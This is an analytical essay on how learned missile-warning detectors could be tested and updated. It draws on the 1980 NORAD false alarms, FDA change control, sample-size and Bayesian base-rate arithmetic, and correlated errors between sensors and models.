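At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on June 3, 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. After the display cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. Then the display showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display showed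 submarine-launched ones.

Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognized the warning as false within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior leaders, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the procedure, after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming.

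The cause was a 46-cent chip in a communications device called a multiplexer. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

NORAD looked for the cause of the June 3 false alarm by running the live system in the same configuration while it was still connected to the bomber force. This set off a second false alarm on the afternoon of June 6, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time officers contained the alarm without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The separate test facility opened less than four months later.

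The diagnosis of a faulty chip was never quite certain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

The 1980 alarms came from a hardware fault and not from a software change, so no procedure for approving updates would have prevented the chip from failing. The design around the chip was another matter. GAO partly blamed insufficient software checks on outgoing messages, and NORAD made several changes:

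- New software traced each message through its preparation, to make sure that what went out matched what had gone in.
- A new display showed NORAD what it was sending to the other command posts, which it had previously been unable to see.
- Line checks used an ordinary test message instead of an attack warning filled with zeros.
- NORAD's commander had to release every outgoing warning message.

Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

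Most of these measures protect a message after the system has composed it. They would do little about a learned detector that mistook a glint of sunlight for a missile, because the false report would arrive intact. Comparing NORAD's data with the sensors' own would expose a bad model at NORAD, but if the model were part of a sensor's processing, both displays would show the same false missile.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views may be fair, since the bombers never left the ground, but the duty officers seemed confused even after they had dismissed the data. The senators themselves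 doubted whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray signals.

### The two regimes compared

| | Medical change control plan | US attack warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves? | FDA, which is independent of the maker | Boards and commanders within the military, with DOT&E approving some test plans |
| When? | Before the maker trains the new model | Apparently change by change |
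| What do they publish? | Usually a summary of the planned changes and tests | Little beyond scheduling rules, titles and a few test results |
| Who can overrule the operator? | FDA, if necessary through the courts | Higher commanders and Pentagon leaders, or Congress by passing a law |

In medicine, the operator is in effect the manufacturer, and FDA can overrule it. The nuclear attack warning system has no comparable outside regulator. Its users, its developers and the people who approve changes to it mostly answer to the same person, the Secretary of Defense.

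Higher authorities have overruled the operator, but not always for safety reasons. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs directed NORAD to use the military's standard command computers, which were not designed to process data in real time. NORAD protested, and it later had to postpone 49 requirements for missile warning because the computers lacked capacity. GAO, which could investigate and publish but not order changes, recommended an exemption in 1978. The Joint Chiefs still had not granted one by 1981.

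Hart and Goldwater found that a typical upgrade to a warning system took five to seven years from concept to operation, and they blamed federal rules for buying computers. GAO found no evidence that the rules were to blame and attributed the 427M's delays to divided management and its unsuitable computers. The military may work faster now, but a process that takes anywhere near five years would be far too slow for a learned model that needs retraining every few months.

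The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires further testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, and the 2023 version gives machine learning as an example of what might cause such a change. The directive covers weapons that select and engage targets, so it probably does not apply to a detector that only warns people. The early warning radars are a harder case because they also supply the tracking data that missile defense interceptors need. A learned model in one of these radars might count as part of a weapon when it guides an interceptor, even if the directive does not cover the same model when it warns NORAD.

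## What can a test show when no attack has ever been recorded?

A medical change control plan relies on tests against known answers. Whether such tests would work for a learned warning detector depends on what the detector has to do, and "detecting a nuclear attack" covers three different tasks.

Plume detection means distinguishing the heat of a burning rocket from sunlight, fires and other sources of heat. Missile identification means working out what kind of rocket it is and where it is going. Attack assessment means judging whether the missiles in view are a nuclear attack. The US military has thousands of recorded examples for plume detection, probably somewhat fewer for missile identification, and none for attack assessment.

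Even a recording of a huge missile raid would not fully fill that gap, because a missile's track does not show what the missile is carrying. Nuño, a naval officer, and Standley, who managed research on nuclear detonation sensors, made this point in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018). They noted that the United States itself has wanted long-range missiles with conventional warheads, so an incoming missile need not mean nuclear war. In their view, the flash and radiation of a detonation show whether the warhead was nuclear. The President would already have had to decide how to respond before that evidence arrived.

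### A thousand launches a year

In July 2025 the general in charge of Space Operations Command said that its missile warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, as Grim reports in *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians*. The website Weapons and Warfare reports that the SBIRS satellites detected more than 1,000 missile and space launches in 2020. According to Futurism's *Tracking Missiles*, an executive at Lockheed Martin, which builds those satellites, spoke of more than 1,000 ballistic missile launches a year worldwide.

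These figures are rough, and Lockheed Martin has a reason to prefer large ones. They are hard to reconcile with Hayes's figure of six to 20 missiles per shift, which would mean more than 4,000 a year even at two shifts a day. Hayes may be including short-range rockets that the others leave out. By any of these counts, the Space Force records at least several hundred launches a year.

The satellites also pick up thousands of events every year that are not missiles, including explosions, fires and plane crashes, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. An Air Force intelligence center keeps a catalog of the infrared and radio signatures of missiles and aircraft. Engineers could use such data to build a good training set for plume detection.

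Test flights are useful for identifying missiles because analysts often know which missile flew, and from where. On December 2, 1990, six weeks before the Gulf War, Iraq fired three Scud missiles across its own territory. US intelligence reported the launches the next day, partly from satellite data, in a document that the National Security Archive has published. So the United States had recordings of the missile before it had to warn anyone about it. But countries usually test missiles one or a few at a time, in peacetime and from familiar sites, so analysts can learn little from test flights about how a detector would perform during a raid.

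Space launches have the most reliable ground truth, because the operator normally announces the launch and other countries can later find the satellite in orbit. A large space rocket also burns for minutes, like an intercontinental missile, so it is a better stand-in than a Scud for plume detection. It is a poor stand-in for the rest of the flight because its payload stays in orbit instead of coming down on a target.

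A model trained on space launches might also learn to recognize the launch pad instead of the rocket, because these launches leave from a small number of known pads. It would score very well in tests but could fail when somebody used a space rocket as a weapon, which has probably happened. In March 2026 Iran fired two missiles at Diego Garcia, an island 3,800 kilometers away with a British and American base, but neither reached it. Savelsberg, a missile defense specialist at the Netherlands Defence Academy, writes in Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran’s missiles, two months into the war* (2026) that they were most likely modified satellite launchers.

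### Missiles fired in wars

Regional wars resemble a nuclear attack more closely than tests do, because crews don't know when the missiles will come and many may be in the air at once.

| Attack | Ballistic missiles, by published counts |
|---|---|
| Iraq on Israel and the Gulf region, 1991 | 81 to 97 |
| Iran on Al Asad Air Base in Iraq, January 2020 | About a dozen or slightly more |
| Iran on Israel, April 2024 | About 120, plus 30 cruise missiles |
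| Iran on Israel, October 2024 | About 200 |
| Iran on Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, June 2025 | 14 |
| Iran war, from February 2026 | More than 500 in the first four days |

The 1991 row gives a range because counts of Scud launches differ. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Iraq’s Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* lists them. US Space Command counted 97 launches from infrared satellite data, and Iraq later reported 93 to United Nations inspectors. Three other published counts range from 81 to 86, though two of them leave out several missiles that failed soon after launch. If Iraq's figure is right, Space Command counted at least four launches that never took place, and if Space Command's is right, Iraq's records are incomplete.

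The disagreement matters for testing because the list of known launches usually comes in large part from the satellites. When they miss a launch and nobody else reports it, the launch never enters the test set, and the measured sensitivity comes out too high. Iraq's count is useful because it did not come from the satellites. Outsiders have much less evidence for the 2026 war. In *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, Cancian and Park added up the reports of four Gulf governments and got 269 missiles by the fourth day, about half of the reported total.

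Medical ground truth has similar faults, because doctors disagree and even a panel of specialists can be wrong. Suppose a model catches 95 percent of real cases and flags 5 percent of healthy patients, but four of every 100 patients whom doctors labeled as sick are in fact healthy. The model would then seem to catch only about 91 percent of cases. Medical device makers can estimate this kind of error by asking more doctors or following the patients. Analysts could handle errors in launch records in much the same way, but they can't do this for attack assessment because there are no recorded attacks to check.

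Recordings from past wars also go out of date. The satellites that recorded the 1991 launches belonged to the Defense Support Program, which dates from 1970. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026. A model that did well on the 1991 recordings would have shown that it could interpret data from sensors no longer in service. Recordings from more recent wars avoid this problem because SBIRS was already operating, but Iran fired nearly all the missiles in those wars. The missiles were conventional, mostly short- and medium-range, and the crews who tracked them were mainly doing theater warning.

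### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the acceptance criteria for a retrained model include a sensitivity of at least 99 percent, shown with 95 percent confidence. If the model's true sensitivity were exactly 99 percent, its chance of detecting *n* independent cases in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This chance drops below 5 percent when *n* reaches 299, so the model must detect 299 cases without a miss to pass. If the test allows one miss, it needs 473 cases.

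The same calculation gives the lowest sensitivity that a perfect score can support:

| Independent cases, all detected | Lowest sensitivity supported, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A non-inferiority test against the old version needs many cases too. If both versions really have the same sensitivity *p*, and the margin is *d*, the number of positive cases for each version is roughly

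*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a model that is worse by the full margin to 2.5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an equally good model an 80 percent chance of passing. With a sensitivity of 95 percent and a margin of five points, *n* comes to about 298. (It is a coincidence that this is so close to 299.)

A test needs fewer cases if it runs both versions on the same recordings, as IMVARIA did with Fibresolve, because the uncertainty comes only from cases where the versions differ. If they differ on 4 percent of cases, about 126 recordings would be enough.

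A five-point margin is generous for attack warning because it could let a version that misses nearly one launch in ten replace one that misses one in twenty. A one-point margin would raise the number of cases required per version from 298 to about 7,500.

For plume detection, the Space Force could collect samples this large. At 1,000 launches a year, it would have 299 positive cases in under four months, although collecting that many for any one type of missile would take longer. For attack assessment, the top row of the table applies. There are no cases to put into the formula, so changing the margin or confidence level doesn't help.

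The test also has to cover the whole chain from sensor to report. Nuño and Standley describe what insiders in nuclear detonation detection call "the silent sensor syndrome". When ground software requires detections from several sensors before it issues a report, it reports fewer real events than any one of the sensors would alone. If two sensors each detect 95 percent of events and their misses are independent, both would detect only about 90 percent. Engineers who tested a retrained model on satellite data alone could easily overlook this loss.

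### Three hundred missiles, one attack

A simulated raid with 300 missiles doesn't satisfy the 299-case requirement, because the formula assumes independent cases and missiles in the same raid share nearly everything that could make a detector fail. They fly on the same day, under the same clouds, and the same sensors and software track them. In a simulation, the same people also chose how each missile would look. If the software stalls when more than 200 tracks arrive together, the detector may lose a third of the raid for that single reason.

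Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent cases a cluster is worth. For *m* missiles in a raid, that number is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the results for any two of the missiles. It is 0 if the results have nothing to do with each other, and 1 if the detector always catches either all of the missiles or none. With a modest correlation of 0.1, a raid of 300 missiles is worth about ten independent cases. At 0.5 it is worth two.

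This correction applies to plume detection, where the task is to detect each missile. In attack assessment the task is to detect an attack, and a raid is one attack no matter how many missiles it contains. Medical researchers similarly don't count 300 heartbeats from one patient as 300 patients.

The military regularly runs simulated raids. According to the 21st Space Wing's 2017 instruction, one of its radar squadrons, the 10th Space Warning Squadron, had permission to play a "Mass Raid" tape every other Wednesday, or 26 times a year, to check the system. If the tape held the same raid each time, a year of perfect results would show that the radar's software still worked, but it would count as only one case of evidence about attacks. Reaching the 99 percent figure would take 299 raids that differ in ways that affect detection.

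The recent wars are also small samples by this standard. The 2024 attacks on Israel involved about 320 ballistic missiles but count as only two raids.

### What simulation is good for

Simulated raids are a good way to test whether a system can handle the load. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome*, Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, who worked with the regional warning system in 2014 and 2015, recalled that its designers meant it to handle "tens" of missiles at a time. The raid of April 2024 was several times larger. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*, Schiess said the system gave the necessary warning but "wasn't good enough" because its reports were delayed. A simulated raid of the same size might have exposed the delays without a war.

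Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* describes how crews built new training simulations after April from the data they had just collected. Engineers also fielded software improvements before Iran attacked again on October 1. One officer said the October crews had better data and much better warning times. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official profile of the officer who led the SBIRS team that day, credits the team with cutting processing times by more than 38 percent.

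This account of the improvement comes from the people who made it, but it is plausible, and it is probably the best public evidence that simulation can prepare a warning system for a large raid. The designers of these simulations had the big advantage of a recent raid by the same country to copy, whereas designers of a simulated nuclear attack on North America would have to start with a guess.

The designers of a simulated attack would have to decide how many missiles the attacker fires, from where, at which targets, in what order, and what else is going on at the time. Intelligence on the enemy's forces would inform these decisions, but nobody could check them against a real attack. A detector's score on the simulated attacks therefore measures how closely its output matches the designers' assumptions.

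Suppose a team writes 1,000 simulated attacks, each with at least 50 missiles, and a retrained model detects all 1,000. Even if the attacks count as independent cases, the result supports a sensitivity of 99.7 percent only for attacks that this team would write. The model may have learned to treat any small group of missiles as a glitch. It would then miss a real attack with five missiles, and more simulated attacks from the same team would not reveal the fault.

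A Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned in a similar way in September 1983, when a new satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts that Petrov doubted the United States would start a war with only five missiles and knew the system had hardly been tested. He correctly decided that the alarm was false. The system had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missiles. Petrov's idea of what an attack would look like helped him that night, but it was untested and would have misled him if the five missiles had been real.

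Synthetic data from a learned model have the same problem, because the model's training data include no nuclear attack either. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to simulate a range of threat scenarios, which would produce far more variety than a human team could. A generator trained on test flights and regional raids can combine them in new ways, and this should help with rare angles, cloud cover or missing data. Its designers would still have to judge which of the scenarios it generates are realistic.

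The usual remedy, which is well worth using, is to have several teams write scenarios independently and to withhold some of the scenarios from the developers. If a model did well on one team's attacks and badly on another's, the developers would learn that it depended on assumptions the teams did not share. The test would not reveal dependence on assumptions that all the teams shared, and military planners with similar training may share many. Nuño and Standley complain that nuclear exercises generally follow one pattern, in which a political quarrel leads to a higher alert and extra staff come in before any weapons are launched. A model that took the alert level into account could learn from such exercises that an attack always follows a raised alert.

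### Peacetime data and a crisis

Most launch records come from ordinary days. Messmer thinks the difference between peacetime and crisis data is one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions, and that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. She is writing about nuclear decision-making in general, but some of her reasons apply directly to a detector.

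An attack may damage the sensors. Savelsberg writes that Iran deliberately attacked missile defense radars in the 2026 war and hit at least two. One was an AN/FPS-132 in Qatar, the same type of radar that helps to watch for missiles aimed at North America. *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, has also spoken of key radars being hit. A model that combines satellite and radar data would have been trained mostly on data from days when both were working. Engineers can and should simulate the loss of a radar by deleting its data, but a damaged radar that keeps sending poor data is harder to simulate.

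Background signals also change in wartime. Cancian and Park report that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, and Israel hit more than 750. Infrared satellites detect explosions and fires, which can be confusing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* attributes most of the false missile alerts it describes from the 1991 Gulf War to misread infrared detections. At least two others began with signals from a radar tracking weather balloons. A false alarm rate measured on quiet days might therefore be far too low for a crisis.

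The other side's behavior may also change, even from one week to the next. Iran had fired dozens of missiles at a time in 2024 and 2025, but after the first two days of the 2026 war it stopped launching large numbers together. Savelsberg is unsure why. Iran may have lost the ability to coordinate or wanted to save missiles. A model tuned to the 2024 raids would have been built around a pattern that Iran had largely abandoned, even though Iran is not known to have been trying to fool the detectors.

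Even so, the warning system seems to have worked in the war. In April 2026, Whiting said it was detecting Iranian launches and passing the information to forces in real time, despite jamming of satellite communications and GPS (Combs 2026, *No one can hear you screen*). He gave no count of launches or misses. His account offers some reassurance about plume detection in a regional war, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would have much stronger reasons to attack the satellites themselves.

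### How far does physics help?

The best reply to these worries is that a detector doesn't need data from a real attack, because physics limits how any missile can look. An intercontinental missile has to burn tons of propellant within a few minutes to reach a speed of around seven kilometers per second. The exhaust is just as hot whether the launch is a test or the start of a war. Once the engines stop, gravity largely determines the path, so radars can calculate where the missile will come down. Engineers routinely use physical models in this way, for example to calculate how much weight a bridge can carry without testing it to collapse.

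The Gulf War offers some evidence that models can usefully predict a weapon's wartime performance before the war begins. Iraq had modified its Scuds to fly farther, and US analysts used models to estimate what the new versions could do. The Defense Intelligence Agency later concluded that wartime launches had confirmed its estimates of their range, payload and accuracy. However, the agency was judging its own estimates, and the Scud was an old and familiar missile.

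The reply seems largely right for plume detection. A model that reliably finds the plumes of many kinds of rocket, in many places and seasons, will probably find the plume of an intercontinental missile fired in an attack. This inference is less certain for a learned model than for a rule engineers derived from the physics, because the learned model may be relying on something other than the plume, such as the launch pad. Testers can look for this by moving recorded plumes to new locations or backgrounds and checking whether the model still finds them.

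Physics can partly help with missile identification, because a missile's range can be calculated from its speed and direction. But many of Iran's medium-range missiles now have warheads that maneuver near the end of their flight, and Savelsberg notes that this makes the point of impact harder to predict.

Physics helps little with attack assessment. From the speed and path of the two missiles fired in March 2026, an analyst could have calculated that they were heading for Diego Garcia, but not whether their warheads were conventional or nuclear, or whether more missiles were about to follow.

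## What does a near-zero chance of attack do to an alarm?

Suppose engineers had somehow measured a warning detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate exactly. An officer looking at an alarm would still not know how likely it was to be true, because that also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded.

### From the hospital ward to the warning center

The intensive care alarm in FDA's guidance is a first example, again with invented numbers. Suppose the device makes 1,000 assessments, and in 50 of them the patient is becoming unstable, a base rate of 5 percent. With a sensitivity of 80 percent, the device catches 40 of the 50. With a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it also sounds in 95 of the 950 assessments of stable patients. Of the 135 alarms, 40 are true, or about 30 percent. Staff can tolerate this because checking a patient takes a minute or two and does no harm.

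This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which turns a detector's error rates into the probability that an alarm is true. With a base rate *b*, a sensitivity *s* and a false alarm rate *f*, the rule is

P(real event, given an alarm) = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The top of the fraction is the share of judgments that produce true alarms, and the bottom is the share that produce any alarm.

Now suppose a much better detector watches for a nuclear missile attack on North America. It never misses an attack, makes one judgment a minute, and raises a false alarm once in a million judgments. Suppose also that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

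A year has 525,600 minutes, so the detector gives about 0.53 false alarms a year, or one every two years. It gives an average of 0.001 true alarms a year. The chance that an alarm is true is therefore 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.5256), or about 0.2 percent. The warning detector is far more accurate than the hospital device, but its alarms are about 150 times less likely to be true.

The base-rate fallacy is the easy mistake of assuming that if a detector errs once in a million judgments, any alarm it raises has a one-in-a-million chance of being false. Computer security specialists have worried about it since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that most learned intrusion detectors still have false alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions reaching one in 1,000. At one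 judgment a minute, even a rate of one in 1,000 would give more than one false alarm a day.

The warning detector is still useful. Before the alarm, the chance that an attack was starting in that minute was about 1 in 526 million, and the alarm raises it to about 1 in 527. That increase justifies looking for more evidence, but the chance is still far too low to justify launching missiles. The detector is also useful when it gives no alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, write that the most important function of the US warning satellites up to then had been to assure leaders that nobody had launched.

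Since almost every alarm will be false, a learned model might do more good by helping to identify false alarms than by raising new ones. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes training an algorithm on past false alerts so that it can quickly test a new alert and recommend restraint where the evidence supports it. The idea is attractive, but the low base rate of attacks makes such an algorithm hard to judge. A program that dismissed every alarm from the detector above would be right 99.8 percent of the time, even though it would dismiss the real attack.

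### Which inputs matter?

When attacks are this rare, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten makes an alarm nearly ten times as likely to be true, and so does a tenfold rise in the chance of attack. Sensitivity affects this probability much less. If the detector caught only half of all attacks, the probability would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, although missing half of all attacks would be a disaster.

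For an alarm to have an even chance of being true, the detector could give only one false alarm in 1,000 years, or one error in 526 million judgments. Similarly, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) concludes that when a system picks out suspects in a large population, its flags lose their meaning once the expected false ones far outnumber the expected true ones.

The assumed rate of one false alarm every two years is plausible. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Marsh (1985) counts six false alarms at NORAD from 1978 to 1980 and none afterwards, an average of just under one a year up to the time of writing. That figure covers the whole warning system, including its computers.

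Sennott and Crissey, whose model Marsh criticizes, instead counted every missile display conference as a false alarm. These conferences were the first and most routine calls that officers held to evaluate a possible threat. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report 43 to 255 of them a year between 1977 and 1983 in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their study of accidental war. In the same years, the more serious threat assessment conference took place either twice a year or not at all. Marsh objects that many of the routine conferences concerned real launches, such as Soviet tests, which NORAD resolved by its usual procedures. With the same assumed chance of attack, roughly one alarm in 800 would be true by Marsh's count, and fewer than one in 40,000 by Sennott and Crissey's. Anyone who quotes a false alarm rate for a warning system therefore has to say what counts as an alarm.

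### Adding a second sensor

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to two sensors using odds instead of probabilities. For the single detector, the odds that an alarm is true are 1 to 526. Suppose a second sensor, a radar, confirms every real attack and wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of the first detector's false alarms. Its confirmation multiplies the odds by 1,000, raising them to nearly two to one (1,000 to 526). An alarm that both sensors support therefore has a 66 percent chance of being true.

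If the radar instead wrongly confirms 1 in 10 of the false alarms, its confirmation multiplies the odds by only ten.

| | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | One every 2 years | 0.2% |
| Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 10 | One every 19 years | 2% |
| Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 | One every 1,900 years | 66% |

The radar could have the same sensitivity and the same overall false alarm rate in both of the lower rows. The rows differ only in how often its mistakes coincide with the satellite's. Even 1 in 1,000 allows for a good deal of overlap, because if the radar also erred once in a million judgments, independently of the satellite, the two would hardly ever err in the same few minutes.

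This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology, which works best against faults that affect only one kind of sensor, such as a glint of sunlight. It helps less when the sensors detect a real rocket that isn't part of an attack. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket rising from an island off Norway, and the warning reached Russia's leaders, who decided not to respond. An infrared satellite could have correctly confirmed the launch without helping to rule out an attack, although detecting no launches anywhere else would have helped. If one false alarm in ten begins with a real rocket whose early path looks threatening, the middle row of the table applies however different the sensors are.

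The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that, in dual phenomenology, unless analysts fully understand where each source's uncertainty comes from, two confirming messages may not be entirely independent and may both contain the same systematic error.

### How learned models come to share mistakes

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from self-driving cars, which combine cameras, radar and laser sensors. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) lists several ways to build in redundancy, such as giving each sensor its own neural network or running a committee of networks on the combined data. These methods could improve reliability only if the errors are independent or weakly correlated. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that software for merging sensor data is often designed on the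 assumption that errors are independent. A delay or a frozen image can corrupt the data before they are merged, and a calibration fault can shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

Two models that share training data can make errors on the same cases even when their designs differ. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists shared training data as one of three situations in which errors are likely to coincide. The other two are overlapping input features and a shared foundation model, which is a large general model that developers adapt to different tasks.

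The largest studies concern language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 300 models, finds that two models often choose the same wrong answer. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not solve the problem. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds positively correlated errors in at least 89 percent of 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. Pairing models from different families barely reduced the shared error.

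These results probably overstate the danger for attack warning, because two language models read the same question, while a satellite and a radar measure different things. But the results suggest that hiring a second contractor to build the radar's model, or choosing a different type of network, would not be enough to make its errors independent.

### An update that passes its own test

Suppose the satellite and the radar each have a learned model, and the radar wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of the satellite's false alarms. To retrain the satellite model, engineers need to know which of its past detections were real missiles, and they use the radar's tracks to decide. This is a sensible way to label thousands of recordings with little effort.

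The new satellite model gives half as many false alarms as the old one and loses no sensitivity, so it meets any acceptance criteria like those in FDA's hospital example. But it has learned to accept whatever the radar accepts, including the radar's mistakes. The radar now wrongly confirms 1 in 10 of the remaining false alarms. False alarms that both sensors support used to occur once in 1,900 years and now occur once in 38. The chance that an alarm supported by both sensors is true has dropped from 66 percent to about 4 percent.

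The test could easily miss mistakes that the alarm shares with the radar. If the test recordings also got their labels from the radar, those mistakes would count as correct answers. FDA asks device makers about the same problem.

A higher share of wrongly confirmed alarms isn't always a bad sign, though. An update might remove only the false alarms caused by sunlight, which the radar would never have confirmed. False alarms confirmed by both sensors would then make up a larger share of those that remain, but their number per year would be the same. So testers should look at that yearly number rather than the share or either sensor's results alone.

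Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed with real models in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model in a system can make the whole system worse, even after engineers retrain the models that use its output. They demonstrated this in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. That system differs from the satellite and radar because one of its models feeds another instead of confirming it, but attack warning has both arrangements.

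### China and the fused verdict

Independence can also disappear by design, when a single model combines the data from every sensor into one answer, which engineers call sensor fusion. The best public evidence that China favors sensor fusion for missile warning comes from Richter and Tom's (2026) Jamestown Foundation article, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. China now has both infrared warning satellites and large radars, so it could require both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it retaliates, but Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't require this.

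Their evidence is mostly technical papers by authors with ties to the Chinese military. In 2022, researchers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by fusing data from several sensors. Papers from 2017 and 2018 used AI-assisted models to combine several sensors' measurements of a missile's characteristics into one output. Some Chinese analysts also expect AI to help tell real alarms from false ones and to give leaders more time. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors worried mainly about missed detections, whereas US military analysts worried more about false alarms.

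Writers affiliated with China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a warning against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom argue that the proposed remedies are nearly all technical, and that China is reluctant to adopt procedures that would slow its response.

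Fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working when a sensor fails. In theory, a fused model that had learned exactly how the sensors behave in attacks and in false alarms would do at least as well as any rule that requires two separate confirmations. But to learn that, it would need examples of attacks, which don't exist, and of the rare occasions when both sensors are wrong at the same time. Without these examples, nobody can check whether a fused score of 99 percent should be believed. An officer with two separate reports can at least ask why one sensor detects missiles and the other does not. Richter and Tom fear that operators with only minutes to decide may rely on the confident fused answer instead.

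They caution that China could use fused results only as advice, or keep a separate assessment for each type of sensor. They found few signs of either in the published writing, but this is weak evidence that China does neither, since a government would not normally publish its rules for confirming a nuclear attack.

### What happens in a crisis?

An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis, when the chance of attack is higher. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, US forces were on heightened alert for 30 days. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and one half, while McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put them at one in 100. Both estimates were of the chance of war, not specifically of a missile attack on North America, but they can serve as rough inputs.

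In 30 days the example detector would make 43,200 judgments and produce an average of 0.043 false alarms. An alarm during the crisis would have been true about 19 percent of the time under Bundy's estimate and about 89 percent of the time under the lower end of Kennedy's. The two men could therefore reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions from the same alarm, even though they had the same intelligence.

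Crises can also produce more false alarms. If the false alarm rate rose tenfold, the figures would drop to about 2 percent for Bundy and 44 percent for Kennedy.

Recent forecasts are closer to Bundy's. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) uses expert forecasts to estimate a 1.3 percent chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030. The estimate rises to 2 percent if China takes control of Taiwan, and to 3.4 percent if the United States deploys nuclear weapons in the region. If the whole 2 percent fell within a 30-day crisis over Taiwan, an alarm from the single detector would have about a one-in-three chance of being true.

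NORAD's Cold War rules took crises into account more crudely. According to the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. When intelligence already pointed to an attack, a single sensor was enough to complete that assessment. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

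Under Bayes' rule, strong enough intelligence can make up for a missing radar. In the example, the radar's confirmation multiplies the odds by 1,000. For intelligence to do the same, the crisis would have to raise the daily chance of attack a thousandfold, which means a chance of about 8 percent over the 30 days. Kennedy's estimate was well above that, and Bundy's was well below it. If Bundy was right, a commander who acted on one sensor would have had a 19 percent chance of facing a real attack, when waiting for a sufficiently independent radar could have removed almost all doubt. A learned model that took the state of the crisis as an input would also have to give it some weight, but its data would include no nuclear crises from which to learn the right weight.

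### Earlier attempts at the calculation

Analysts have applied probability to nuclear warning for decades. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) modeled the reliability of US nuclear command and compared four policies for responding to an attack. They reasoned that the right policy depends partly on how far leaders can trust the warning. In a thesis the same year, Marsh found that accidental war was significantly more likely if the United States launched on warning than if it launched under attack.

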